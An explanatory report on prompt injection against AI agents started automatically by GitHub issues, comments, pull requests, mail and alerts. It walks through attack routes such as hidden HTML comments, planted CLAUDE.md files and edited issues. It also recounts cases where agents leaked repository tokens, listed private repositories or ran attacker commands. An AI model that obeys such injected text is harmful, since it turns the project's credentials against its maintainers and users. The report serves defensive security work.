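# Prompt injection through event-triggered automation: how issues, comments and other outside text become an AI agent's input

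## What is an event-triggered AI agent, and what is prompt injection?

An event-triggered AI agent is a language model with tools that starts work when something happens on a platform, without a person typing a request. In software projects, the trigger is usually a contribution from the public, such as a bug report, a proposed change or a comment, which the agent then sorts, reviews or answers. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker places instructions in text that a language model will process, and the model may follow them as though they came from the people who set up the system. Event-triggered agents are exposed to this attack because, on a public project, anyone with an account can write text that the agent will read, and the agent often has credentials that the writer lacks.

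Most of the research concerns GitHub, a website where software projects keep their code and discuss it. Each project has a repository, which holds its files and their history. An issue is a discussion thread, with a title and a body, for reporting a bug or requesting a feature. A pull request is a proposal to change the code, and it includes a title, a description, a discussion and the changed files. People who cannot write to the repository make their changes in a fork, which is a copy of the repository under their own account, and send the pull request from there. A comment is a reply on an issue or a pull request.

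A maintainer has write access to the repository and is responsible for it. An outsider has an account on the platform but no write access, so they cannot change the project's code or settings. On most public repositories, outsiders can still open issues, send pull requests and comment. Open-source projects depend on them for bug reports and fixes.

### One issue from start to end

Labelling new issues is the standard first exercise for an agent of this kind. GitHub's *Meet the Workflows* (2026) calls issue triage, the first sorting of incoming reports, the "hello world" of the field. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives a short, simplified version of a labelling workflow from the repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

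When a stranger opens an issue on GitHub, this is an event, meaning an activity in a repository that can start an automated run. The event comes with an event payload, a structured record of what happened. For a new issue, the payload includes the issue's number, along with the title and body exactly as the stranger typed them.

The event starts a workflow, which is a file in the repository that lists the events that start a run and the work the run performs. GitHub Actions, the service that runs workflows, is older than the agents. Projects use it mainly to build and test their code after each change, a practice called continuous integration (CI). The labelling workflow lists a single event, the opening of an issue, so the stranger can start it by opening an issue, even without permission to edit the workflow file.

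A workflow consists of jobs, and a job consists of steps. According to GitHub's documentation, each step either runs a script or calls an action, which is a prewritten, reusable component. All the steps of a job run on the same machine, called a runner, so one step can leave data there for the next. GitHub supplies a fresh virtual machine for each run unless the project provides its own hardware.

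The run also needs credentials. At the start of every job, GitHub creates a repository token, GITHUB_TOKEN, which the job can use to read or change the repository that holds the workflow, and no other. How much it can change depends on the job's permissions. A workflow can also receive secrets, which are credentials the maintainers have stored in the repository's settings. A typical secret is the key to which calls to a model are billed. Others may be far more valuable, such as a token for publishing new versions of the software.

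The first job in the labelling workflow has a step that calls codex-action, an agentic action, which is a reusable component that runs an agent. An agent is a language model that can use tools, which are operations that the surrounding program performs at the model's request, such as running a shell command, editing a file or calling GitHub's API. The step gives the action a prompt template written by the maintainers. In it, they ask the model to choose labels for the issue, leave placeholders for the issue's title and body, and specify the answer format at the end. GitHub fills the placeholders from the event payload. The model then receives one continuous text, with the stranger's words between the maintainers' words.

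Codex returns a list of labels. A second job takes the list and runs a short script that attaches each label to the issue, before any maintainer has looked at the issue or the labels.

The same task can be automated without a model. GitHub publishes a tutorial for a workflow that adds a label such as "triage" to every new or reopened issue, whatever the issue contains. An agent is useful because it can read the issue and choose a label based on the content. GitHub's own example of a triage agent does more than the Codex one. The agent is instructed to find open issues without labels, analyse each title and body, choose among seven permitted labels, research the issue in the project's code, and post a comment that explains the choice and suggests how to address the issue.

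### What projects use such agents for

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, divide the agents on GitHub into four classes by role:

- Issue triage agents label, classify and prioritise new issues and look for duplicates of earlier ones.
- Code review agents comment on pull requests, and some can approve them or ask for changes.
- CI agents run inside a workflow with a shell and whatever the workflow's environment contains, often including tokens and secrets.
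- Coding agents read issues, pull requests and files in order to write code. This class takes in the assistants that developers use in their own editors, so not all of its members start by themselves.

In practice, one agentic action can serve several roles, so the boundaries are loose. Anthropic describes two modes for its claude-code-action. In one, the agent responds when someone writes "@claude" in a comment, and it may answer a question, fix a bug or build a feature. In the other, it runs immediately with a prompt from the workflow file. The standard installation asks for permission to read and write the repository's contents, issues and pull requests, and the maintainers store the key for the model as a secret. Google's *Meet your new AI coding teammate* says that new issues or pull requests start run-gemini-cli, which works in the background and also accepts tasks from people who mention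 it in a thread.

OpenAI's codex-action can review code or apply patches, according to *Codex GitHub Action*. In OpenAI's *Auto-fix CI failures with Codex*, a failed workflow run triggers the agent, which inspects the repository, makes a minimal fix, reruns the tests and opens a pull request for a person to review. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) also lists maintaining documentation as a use, along with review, triage and repairing failing tests.

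Besides the prompt in the workflow, many of these agents load an agent configuration file from the project, commonly named CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md. Anthropic recommends such a file for coding style, review criteria and project-specific rules. The agent program treats the file's contents as guidance from the project's owners, which matters when someone else can supply the file.

### Indirect prompt injection

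Suppose the issue in the labelling example contains a plausible bug report followed by a sentence telling the model to ignore the report and choose the label for urgent security problems. A maintainer would recognise that the stranger wrote that sentence, and would probably find it odd. The model can't tell as reliably whose sentence it is, because it receives the maintainers' request and the stranger's text in a single sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes.

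In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that prompt injection is hard to prevent because a language model predicts the next token from all the text so far, and nothing in that operation separates instructions from data. In SQL injection, an older attack on databases, an attacker also enters data, for example in a web form, that the system executes as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the data to the database separately so that the database engine never interprets it as a command. Language models have no equivalent. Developers can train a model to prioritise its instructions, or they can mark outside text as data, and both methods can make an attack harder. David C judges that such methods add a distinction that the technology does not inherently make,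 and that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

A model does not follow every instruction in its input. In the example, it may well ignore the stranger's order and label the bug correctly. But the maintainer has no guarantee that it always will, because the stranger can open as many issues as the platform allows, and the next one may contain a better-worded attempt.

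The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In early discussions, the attacker was usually the user, who typed into a chatbot to get around its restrictions or make it reveal its hidden instructions. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for instructions that an attacker places in content a model will read while doing a task for someone else. The systems it targeted, including the GPT-4 version of Bing Chat and code-completion engines, are now dated, but its analysis has held up better. Greshake and colleagues argued that when an application fetches outside text and gives it to a model, processing that text can amount to running a stranger's program.

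They also distinguished passive from active delivery. In passive delivery, the attacker leaves text somewhere, such as on a web page, and waits for a model to retrieve it. In active delivery, the attacker sends the text, for example by email, to a system that processes incoming messages automatically. Opening an issue on a repository with a triage agent is much closer to active delivery, because the attacker decides when the text arrives and its arrival starts the agent.

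Wang and colleagues identify two routes by which injected text can do damage in a workflow, and the labelling example contains both. On the prompt-to-agent path, outside text reaches the agent's prompt and can steer how the agent uses its tools. If codex-action has a shell available, the stranger's sentence might influence which commands the agent runs. On the prompt-to-script path, outside text shapes the model's output, which a later script uses. The script in the second job attaches whatever labels the first job returns, so a stranger who influences the model's answer can change what the script does, even if the model never uses a tool.

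Both routes differ from script injection, an older workflow weakness in which a workflow pastes an issue's title directly into a shell command. Script injection only works if the attacker writes text that the shell will run as code, whereas ordinary sentences can be enough to manipulate an agent.

### Whose words and whose authority

Computer security researchers had a name for the underlying problem, the "confused deputy", long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the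 destination for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write in that directory and let it overwrite the records.

The user had supplied only a file name. The power to destroy the file came from the compiler, which, in Hardy's analysis, carried authority from both its user and its operators and had no way to keep the two apart. Hardy adds that the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong when the compiler gained its extra permission. Likewise, a prompt that mixes an issue with instructions does little harm while the model can only return text for a person to read, but it can do much more harm once the agent has a shell and a token that can write to the repository.

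In the labelling case, the outsider cannot push code, read secrets or edit other people's issues, but an agent with the right permissions can do some or all of these things, and it may do them on the outsider's behalf. Isbarov and colleagues connect this with what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside. An agent in a workflow can easily have all three, since it may hold a token, read issues from outsiders and post public comments.

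Whether a text is an attack depends on more than its wording. Nakibly and Babo point out that a project may configure its own triage agent to skip an issue, but an outsider who tells the same agent to skip a security check is attacking the project. They also distinguish issues and pull requests from README files, the introductory pages of repositories. Maintainers write the README and visitors' agents read it, so a malicious README endangers the visitors. Anyone can write issues and pull requests, and the maintainers' own agents read them, so the likely victim is the project.

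Hardy's remedy was to have the user give the compiler a capability instead of a bare file name. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The compiler would use the user's capability for the debugging output and its own for the statistics, so it could not mistakenly apply one party's authority to the other's request. David C doubts that language models, which he calls "inherently confusable" deputies, can be fixed as completely. He advises designers to assume that an attacker can misdirect the model, and to estimate the possible damage by asking what the attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. An attacker could cause only a nuisance through an agent limited to suggesting one of seven labels, but could use an agent that holds a publishing token to send a malicious release to everyone who installs the software.

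## How does an outsider's text become the agent's input?

An outsider's text can influence an agent only after something starts a run and the workflow or the agent then places the text where the model will read it. The event that starts the run largely determines which credentials the agent can use. Sometimes the outsider causes that event, but a maintainer, another program or a schedule can also start a run in which the model reads an outsider's text.

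### Which events an outsider can cause

The events listed in a workflow file are its triggers. The table below shows how nine triggers work on a public repository. A branch is a separate line of versions of a project's files, and the default branch is the main one, which outsiders cannot change. "Possible" in the last column means that the maintainers can give such a run secrets and a token with write access, though cautious maintainers may give it neither.

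| Trigger | Who can start the run | Source of the workflow file | Secrets and write token |
|---|---|---|---|
| `issues` | Anyone with an account, by opening an issue | Default branch | Possible |
| `issue_comment` | Anyone with an account, by commenting on an issue or pull request | Default branch | Possible |
| `discussion` | Anyone with an account, if the project has a discussion forum | Default branch | Possible |
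| `pull_request` | Anyone with an account, by sending a pull request from a fork | The pull request's merge commit | From a fork: no secrets, read-only token |
| `pull_request_target` | The same people, unless a policy blocks the event | Default branch | Possible |
| `workflow_run` | GitHub, when another workflow starts or finishes, so an outsider may cause it indirectly | Default branch | Possible, even if the first run had neither |
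| `repository_dispatch` | An outside system with a credential for the repository | Default branch | Possible |
| `schedule` | A clock | Default branch | Possible |
| `workflow_dispatch` | Someone with write access, on request | The branch that person selects | Possible |

The pull request rows follow GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* as of late November 2026. The entries for comments and `workflow_run` rely on older documentation. An earlier edition of GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows* says that comment-triggered workflows run from the default branch, and GitHub (2021) says that `workflow_run` has secrets and a read/write token.

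Four of these triggers let an outsider directly start a run that may have access to secrets: `issues`, `issue_comment`, `discussion` and `pull_request_target`. Two security developers at the Python Software Foundation warn about such triggers in a post excerpted in Slashdot's *Python Devs Document 'De-fanging Dangerous Triggers In GitHub Actions'* (2026). GitHub allows outsiders to start such runs because the workflow file comes from the default branch, so the outsider supplies only data and the project's own code decides what to do with it. That reasoning works for a script that adds a fixed label to every issue, but it is weaker for an agent, because the data can influence what the agent decides to do.

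### pull_request and pull_request_target

When someone opens a pull request, GitHub prepares a merge commit, a trial version of the project that includes the proposed changes. A workflow with the `pull_request` trigger runs from this version, and even the workflow file comes from it, so an outsider can rewrite the workflow that will test their contribution. To make this safe, GitHub gives runs from forks a read-only token, withholds all other secrets, and applies approval policies to prevent misuse of its machines.

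These limits prevent a review agent started by `pull_request` from calling its model when the contribution comes from a fork, because the key to the model is itself a secret. Outsiders' contributions are often the ones a busy open-source project most wants help with. When Isbarov and colleagues tested attacks on live workflows, they changed the trigger of Google's Gemini workflow from `pull_request` to `pull_request_target` so that secrets would be available to pull requests from forks. Their Gemini results therefore describe a more exposed setup than the one Google supplied.

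The same pull request activity triggers `pull_request_target`, but GitHub takes the workflow file from the default branch. It also takes the project's code from there unless the workflow's author specifies otherwise. Because no code from the fork runs by default, GitHub lets the workflow use secrets and a token with write access. GitHub intends the trigger for jobs such as labelling contributions from forks.

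The classic mistake, known as a "pwn request", is to override this default by fetching and running the outsider's code, usually to test it. The outsider then only needs to put harmful commands in a build script, and the project's workflow runs them with the project's credentials.

GitHub has restricted the `pull_request_target` trigger several times since late 2025. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) announced that, from 8 December 2025, the workflow file would always come from the default branch. Previously it came from whichever branch the pull request proposed to change, so an attacker could open a pull request against an old branch and run a vulnerable workflow that the maintainers had already fixed on the default branch.

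In June 2026, GitHub (2026) released version 7 of `actions/checkout`, the standard component for copying a project's code onto the runner. This version blocks fetching a fork's pull request code in `pull_request_target` runs and in some `workflow_run` runs. GitHub planned to add this block to older supported versions on 16 July, and did so on 20 July, according to the newsletter Main Branch. Projects whose workflows specify an exact version of the component have to upgrade separately.

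*pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (GitHub, 2026) announced a broader restriction. From 2 December 2026, GitHub would block the `pull_request_target` trigger in all public repositories unless a project's policy explicitly allowed it. GitHub had first scheduled this for 2 November. In late November the rule was still in evaluate mode, which lets runs continue and shows maintainers which ones the rule would stop. GitHub (2026) had introduced the policies in June to control who can start workflows and which events can do so.

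These changes reduce the chance that a privileged run will execute an outsider's code, but they do much less to protect a model that reads an outsider's text. GitHub tells maintainers who fetch a fork's code with this trigger to make sure the workflow only inspects it as data and never executes it. A program that counts changed lines can meet this condition. A review agent also only inspects the code, but a sentence in a code comment may change what the agent does next.

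GitHub says the checkout protection does not cover other events such as `issue_comment`, or code that a workflow fetches with git or GitHub's command-line program (The Hacker News, 2026). None of these changes protects an agent that labels new issues, because it does not use `pull_request_target` and may never fetch a contributor's code.

Older risk ratings can mislead for a similar reason. The Apache Software Foundation's *Important Security Information for GitHub Actions* compares four triggers and rates `pull_request` as low risk, `workflow_run` as high and `pull_request_target` as critical. It leaves out issues and comments, which start many of the agents discussed in this report.

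### Routes from the platform to the model

The most direct route is for the workflow to paste a field of the event payload into the prompt, as in the labelling example. Issue titles and bodies were the source in 429 of the 496 exploitable workflows that Wang and colleagues confirmed. Other fields are easier to overlook, such as a pull request's branch name and commit messages (the short notes that accompany each change), which the sender also chooses. Some workflows paste the entire event payload into the prompt as text, including fields the maintainers may not have considered. An earlier step can also write the outsider's text to a file or an environment variable (a named value that programs on the runner can read), and the agent can receive it from there.

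An agent can also fetch the outsider's text with a tool. The workflow may give it only an issue number, which the agent then uses to read the issue. In GitHub's triage example from the previous section, the agent looks for unlabelled issues on its own. Wang and colleagues recommend passing only the number and restricting the commands the agent can use to retrieve the issue, so that the outsider's words do not appear inside the maintainers' prompt. The model still reads those words, but as the result of a tool call.

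This route is harder to find by examining workflow files, because the agent decides what to fetch during the run. It may fetch text from well outside the project. Isbarov and colleagues mention web pages that an agent opens for research and code comments in third-party dependencies, the outside packages a project relies on.

Pull requests add a third route, through files. To review a change, an agent may work in a copy of the project that already contains the contributor's files. An attacker can put instructions in the files the agent reads for review, such as source code and documentation. A contributor's agent configuration file is a more serious problem, because the agent program loads it as guidance from the project's owners.

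Isbarov and colleagues describe an attack in which an outsider adds or changes a file such as CLAUDE.md in a pull request. The workflow copies the merge commit onto the runner, and the agent program loads the file before the review begins. The file therefore helps direct the review of its own pull request before anyone has accepted the contribution. The researchers consider this more dangerous than text in a pull request's description, which the model receives with less authority and which recent models increasingly resist.

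Whether an outsider can use this route depends on the trigger. With `pull_request`, the contributor's files are present by default, but secrets are absent if the contribution comes from a fork. With `pull_request_target`, secrets may be present, but the current version of `actions/checkout` blocks fetching the fork's files by default. A workflow can still have access to both the files and the secrets if its author disables that protection or fetches the files another way.

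A platform can avoid the problem for a particular file by ignoring unmerged versions of it. GitLab reads `agent-config.yml`, the file that configures its agents' environment, only from the default branch. That file sets limits such as network access, so an unmerged change to it can't loosen them. The rule does not by itself protect every instruction file that an agent might load.

On some of these routes, the model can read text that a maintainer does not see. GitHub issues and comments use Markdown, which accepts HTML comments, notes that stay in the underlying text but do not appear on the web page. An issue can therefore look like an ordinary bug report on the page but contain an additional paragraph for the model. Isbarov and colleagues cite Guan's earlier *Comment and Control* (2026), which attacked the same kinds of workflow through titles, issue bodies and hidden HTML comments. They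 also cite an attack on coding assistants that used invisible characters to hide instructions in configuration files from human reviewers. A maintainer who reads a contribution on the web page before approving a run may therefore miss hidden instructions.

Scheduled runs collect text that outsiders left earlier. Wang and colleagues analysed an official example from Google's run-gemini-cli repository that triages issues on a schedule. One step lists issues with their numbers, titles and bodies, and the workflow puts the whole list into Gemini's prompt. Gemini returns issue numbers with labels for each, and a script applies the labels.

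The script checked that the labels were permitted, but not that each issue number belonged to the batch. An instruction in one person's issue could therefore cause the script to relabel a different issue or pull request. Google changed the workflow after Wang and colleagues reported the problem. The workflow ran on a schedule, so a check on who started it would not have identified the outsider.

A similar delay occurs when one workflow passes its results to another. Projects use `workflow_run` to separate risky work from privileged work. The first workflow tests a contribution without secrets, and the second, which has them, processes the results. GitHub Security Lab warns that any data from the first workflow remains untrusted. If the second workflow gives an agent the logs of a failed test, the contributor may have written part of those logs, because the contributed code can print any text.

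Small details of the platform can block such a route. Isbarov and colleagues tried an attack that depended on `workflow_run` and a pull request from a fork, but the agent's workflow never ran because GitHub leaves the event payload's list of related pull requests empty for forks. A simulation without this detail would have shown the attack succeeding.

### Both paths through the Codex issue labeller

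Wang and colleagues define their two paths, prompt-to-agent and prompt-to-script, using terms from taint analysis, a method that marks data from an untrusted source and follows it through a program. Sources are values an outsider can influence, such as an issue's title, and sinks are the places where that influence can have an effect. A guard is a check that keeps the outsider from reaching the sink, such as a rule that only maintainers can start the agent.

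A prompt-to-agent path exists if data from a source reaches the prompt of an agent with tools and no effective guard stops it. A prompt-to-script path continues through the model's output to a later operation that changes something. If ⇝ means "can flow into", the two paths are:

- Prompt-to-agent: outsider's text ⇝ agent's prompt
- Prompt-to-script: outsider's text ⇝ model's prompt → model's output ⇝ later operation

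The plain arrow in the second path represents an assumption that a tainted prompt always produces tainted output. Wang and colleagues assume this because ordinary taint analysis follows copies of data, while a model's answer can depend on an outsider's words without containing any of them. The assumption overestimates the danger in any single run, since the model may ignore the injected text. They do not count a warning in the prompt, such as an instruction to ignore injection attempts, as a guard, because the model reads the warning together with the injected text.

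Their simplified version of the Codex workflow contains both paths. In order, its main lines do the following:

1. The trigger is `issues`, limited to newly opened ones, so any GitHub user can start the workflow.
2. The first job, `get-labels`, calls `codex-action`, which runs the agent.
3. The setting `allow-users: "*"` disables the action's own restriction on who can start it. A triage workflow has a reason to do this, since most people who report bugs have no write access.
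4. The `prompt` field contains the maintainers' request, and GitHub inserts `github.event.issue.title` and `github.event.issue.body` into it. The prompt-to-agent path ends here.
5. The agent's last message, `final-message`, becomes the output of the first job under the name `labels`.
6. The second job, `apply-labels`, stores this output in an environment variable. It takes the issue number from the event payload.
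7. A shell script extracts each label from the output and calls `gh issue edit`, a command of GitHub's command-line program, to attach it. The prompt-to-script path ends here.

If the agent follows an instruction in a stranger's issue, the damage on the prompt-to-agent path occurs in the first job, while the agent is running. The extent of the damage depends on the tools and credentials available in that job. The second job runs too late to prevent it, even if its script checks every label perfectly.

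On the prompt-to-script path, the agent may do nothing unusual. It returns a correctly formatted list that includes a label the stranger chose, and the second job attaches that label. The damage in this example is small because the issue number comes from the event payload, so the stranger can affect only their own issue. Google's scheduled workflow, by contrast, let the model supply the issue number as well as the labels. The script here also passes each label to the command as a quoted value, so the shell does not interpret it as code.

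A false label could matter more if it triggered another workflow. According to GitHub's *Trigger a workflow*, a label that a workflow adds with the repository token does not start the workflows that normally react to new labels, but one added with a different credential might. Either way, a maintainer who sorts issues by label will see the wrong result. OpenAI acknowledged the report from Wang and colleagues.

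### The difference from script injection

The older attack, script injection, also starts with a comment or an issue. *Reviewing GitHub Actions workflows & tokens*, a thread on the Julia programming language's forum, describes a case from a Python package. One of the project's workflows printed the text of each new comment, probably for debugging. GitHub inserted the comment into the shell script before the shell read the script. An attacker posted a comment containing shell syntax for running a command, and the shell ran the command.

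The attack works because the shell cannot distinguish the inserted text from the script around it, and a model has a similar difficulty with a prompt. But a shell follows strict rules, so inserted text has an effect only if it has special meaning in the shell's syntax, and then it works every time. The workflow can reliably prevent the attack by storing the comment in an environment variable, which the script refers to in quotation marks. The shell then treats the comment as a value, whatever characters it contains.

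Prompt injection does not depend on syntax, so there are no special characters to remove. Moving the text into a variable does not help if the workflow then gives the variable's contents to the model. However, an attacker cannot be sure that the model will follow the injected instructions.

The two attacks can also happen in sequence. GitHub's collection of starter workflows included a template, `summary.yml`, that asked a model to summarise each new issue and posted the summary as a comment. Wang and colleagues found that it inserted the model's answer into a shell command between single quotation marks. A single quotation mark in the answer ended the quoted text, and the shell interpreted what followed as part of the script, so even an ordinary apostrophe could break the command. If an attacker wrote an issue that led the model to produce a suitable answer, the shell would run part of that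 answer as code.

GitHub fixed the template in late February 2026 by passing the summary to the shell as a variable. Copies of the old version remained in other projects, and Wang and colleagues' scanner found 93 of them. The fix solves the shell problem completely but leaves the prompt-to-script path in place, because an outsider may still influence the summary that the workflow posts as a comment in the project's name. A reader might trust a link in that comment more than the same link in the outsider's own issue.

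Attackers can use several of these methods in one campaign. Elastic Security Labs' *CI/CD pipeline abuse* describes HackerBot-Claw, an automated campaign in February 2026 that searched public repositories for exploitable workflows. Its techniques included commands hidden in branch and file names, direct script injection, and prompt injection against code reviewers based on Anthropic's Claude model.

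### Agents started by mail, tickets and alerts

Outside text can reach an agent in the same way on platforms other than GitHub and in work that doesn't involve code. Isbarov and colleagues reproduced two of their configuration-file attacks on GitLab and on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Outside software development, a company might have an agent that reads each message to its support address, looks up the customer and drafts or sends a reply. The incoming message is the event, its subject and body are the event payload, and the agent's access to customer records is the authority that the sender lacks. Sending the message is easier than opening an issue because the attacker needs only the address. A support ticket submitted through a web form works the same way.

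The two settings can also connect through the `repository_dispatch` trigger, which lets outside systems start a workflow using GitHub's API. Tessl's *Advanced triggers* lists webhooks and monitoring systems among the trigger's uses. A webhook is a message that one service sends automatically to another when something happens. An outsider cannot use this trigger directly, because the sender needs a credential for the repository.

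An outsider may be able to write part of what a trusted system sends. Suppose a monitoring service detects an error on a shop's website and starts an agent to investigate. The alert may quote the input that caused the error, such as the text a visitor typed into a search box. If the workflow includes the alert in the prompt, a visitor without a GitHub account has written part of the agent's input. The run's records will show the monitoring service as the sender, so a rule that admits only trusted senders would let the alert through.

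## Why does a person who runs an agent by hand not face the same danger?

A developer who runs an agent by hand decides when it starts and writes the request it receives. With an event-triggered agent, a stranger can start it by opening an issue and can often write part of the request. Running the agent by hand removes only this danger, because the developer may still ask it to read an issue, a web page or a project that a stranger wrote.

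The table compares a developer who types requests to a coding agent on their own computer with a workflow that starts an agent for every new issue in a public repository.

| | A person runs the agent | An event starts the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the prompt | The user | The maintainers write a template, and an outsider may write the text that fills it |
| Who chooses when the agent runs | The user | Whoever causes the event, often an outsider |
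| Who sees the tool calls before they happen | The user, if the program asks for approval | Usually nobody |
| Whose credentials the agent uses | The user's own, including any it can find on their computer | The project's repository token and any secrets the workflow supplies |
| How many attempts a stranger gets | One each time a user has the agent read the stranger's text | As many as the platform lets them make |

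When Anthropic published *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, its coding agent, Claude Code, asked users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. An automated workflow has no user to ask, so its maintainers choose the agent's tools in advance. One of the workflows that Isbarov and colleagues tested, for a coding agent called Cline, placed no restriction on the agent's tools.

An attack on a developer who runs an agent by hand can do more damage than an attack on a workflow with few permissions. The repository token GitHub gives a workflow works for a single repository, whereas a developer's computer may hold keys to cloud servers, private projects and other services.

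The number of attempts matters because models follow injected instructions only some of the time. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% chance per attempt, a stranger who gets 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts may not be independent. When Isbarov and colleagues ran each attack five times on GitHub, the result of a given attack was the same every time, so an attacker may gain little from posting the same text again.

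An attacker can instead improve the text before posting it. The workflow file in a public repository often contains the maintainers' prompt, so the attacker can reconstruct most of what the model will receive and test different wordings in private. Isbarov and colleagues included this kind of private testing in their test framework, where each attempt took less than five seconds, while a live run usually took one or two minutes. Someone who targets an interactive user has to guess what the user will ask the agent to do, although some requests, such as installing a project, are easy to guess.

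### Hostile text in interactive use

RoguePilot, an attack that the security company Orca Security demonstrated, began when a developer opened GitHub Codespaces from an issue. Codespaces is a cloud development environment with a code editor and the Copilot assistant already installed. Copilot immediately received the issue's description as its prompt, so a stranger had written its task even though the developer chose when to start.

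Orca Security first added a line to an issue asking Copilot to talk like a pirate, and Copilot did. The full attack used an HTML comment to hide instructions for Copilot to fetch a pull request that the attacker had prepared. The pull request contained a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another file. In this case, it pointed to the file where Codespaces stored the repository token, outside the project folder. Copilot had a safeguard against working outside that folder, but it did not check where links led, so Copilot read the token.

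Copilot then wrote the token into a web address inside a new data file. The editor automatically contacted that address to find out how to check the file's format, which sent the token to the attacker's server. Anyone with the token could read and change the repository. SecurityWeek reports that the attack did not require the user's approval. According to The Hacker News, GitHub's owner, Microsoft, has since fixed the vulnerability, which became public in February 2026.

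An outsider cannot fill the agent's task field if the user writes the task. But RoguePilot shows that a product can remove that protection by sending the agent a prompt when the user clicks something. Orca Security advises vendors not to prompt agents automatically with text from issues, pull requests or repositories.

In June 2026, Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network (0DIN), which collects research on AI vulnerabilities, published a demonstration in which the developer did write the request. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) asked Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running. The project's instructions looked normal, and none of its files contained the attacker's final command.

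Claude Code installed the project's packages and tried to use the project. The program stopped and displayed an error message with an instruction to run a setup command, which Claude Code ran. The command started a script that looked up a text record in the domain name system, the internet's directory of addresses, and executed its contents. The attacker controlled the record, which contained a command that gave them remote control of the computer with the developer's permissions. They could then take any keys in the developer's environment or install a way to get back in later.

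Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* describes this as a proof of concept, and Hall and Engelbrecht give no success rate. A developer who followed the setup instructions without an agent would have run the same script with the same result. The agent made the attack easier by reading the error and choosing the next command itself, when the developer might otherwise have become suspicious. Hall and Engelbrecht say nobody had to approve a suspicious command, but they do not say whether Claude Code was asking for approval at all.

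Files that developers choose to add to a project can carry malicious instructions too. Isbarov and colleagues cite AIShellJack, an evaluation that placed attacks in rule files for the coding assistants Copilot and Cursor and reached 84% success in getting them to run malicious commands. In that setting, developers had already added the file to their project, for instance from a public collection, whereas in the workflow attacks the file arrives with a contribution that nobody has accepted yet.

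### Runs that a maintainer starts on an outsider's text

Many agents on GitHub start when a maintainer assigns them an issue or mentions them in a discussion, so an outsider cannot start them at will. But if an outsider wrote the issue, they still supplied most of the input, and the agent still works with the project's credentials.

GitHub released a preview of such an agent for Copilot in May 2025. When a maintainer assigned it an issue, it wrote code, saved it on a new branch and opened a pull request. The security researcher adnanthekhan, in *Copilot or Coconspirator*, found that an outsider could change the issue after the maintainer assigned it but before Copilot first read it. The outsider would post a reasonable feature request, wait for the assignment, then immediately add instructions for Copilot. Afterwards they could restore the original text and delete the record of the edit.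 Even a maintainer who had inspected the issue carefully would have approved a different text from the one Copilot read.

In the demonstration, the added instructions asked for a new workflow that passed the repository's secrets to an action the attacker controlled, and Copilot wrote it. GitHub had anticipated that Copilot might create a dangerous workflow, so it required a maintainer to approve every workflow run that Copilot triggered. This rule did not cover runs that other people triggered, so the attacker could open a pull request against Copilot's branch from their own account, and the workflow would run with access to the secrets.

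GitHub blocked this way of starting the workflow within days and fixed the timing problem in July 2025, but maintainers still have to judge the text they assign to the agent. adnanthekhan had put the instructions in the final part of a link's address, where few readers would look. Copilot's agent ignores HTML comments, according to the researcher's account of GitHub's documentation, but it can't ignore every part of an issue that a maintainer might overlook. Guan's *Comment and Control* also describes an attack on Copilot's agent.

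Workflows triggered by mentions have a similar problem. The Cline workflow started whenever a comment on an issue contained "@cline", regardless of who wrote it, and gave the agent the body of that issue. Isbarov and colleagues wrote an issue that looked like a request for routine diagnostics, and in all five runs Cline listed the owner's private repositories in its response. These runs used gpt-4o-mini, a small, old model, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

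The researchers recommend accepting mentions only from the repository's owner or members of its organisation. This check stops an outsider from starting Cline, but a maintainer who writes "@cline, can you look into this?" under the outsider's issue still sends that issue to the agent. The outsider then gets one attempt for each issue that persuades a maintainer to ask Cline for help. A well-written bug report is likely to work, so an attacker has a reason to make the visible part of the issue useful.

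### What human approval is worth

A person can approve an agent's work before it starts, or approve individual actions while it runs. GitHub supports the first by letting a project require a maintainer's permission before any job starts in an outside contributor's workflow run. Isbarov and colleagues point out that withholding permission blocks every attack they studied, because the agent never runs. Once a maintainer gives permission, the agent is exposed again, because it receives the same text, tools and credentials as it would without the approval step.

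This step therefore helps only if the maintainer notices something wrong. They have to judge how a model might react to the contribution, including any hidden text. Reviewing each contribution first also gives up part of the benefit of automation, because contributors have to wait for a person before the agent can help them.

A person who approves each action has something more concrete to judge, such as a command that would send a file to an unknown server. But users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not show that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, which suggests that they pay more attention when asked about the work as a whole.

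Anthropic also reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

These results may overstate how careless users are, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose. Anthropic also used the results to promote an automatic replacement for human approval. On the other hand, the commands in the experiment were obviously dangerous. In the 0DIN attack, an approval request might have shown only an ordinary setup command, which even an attentive user could accept.

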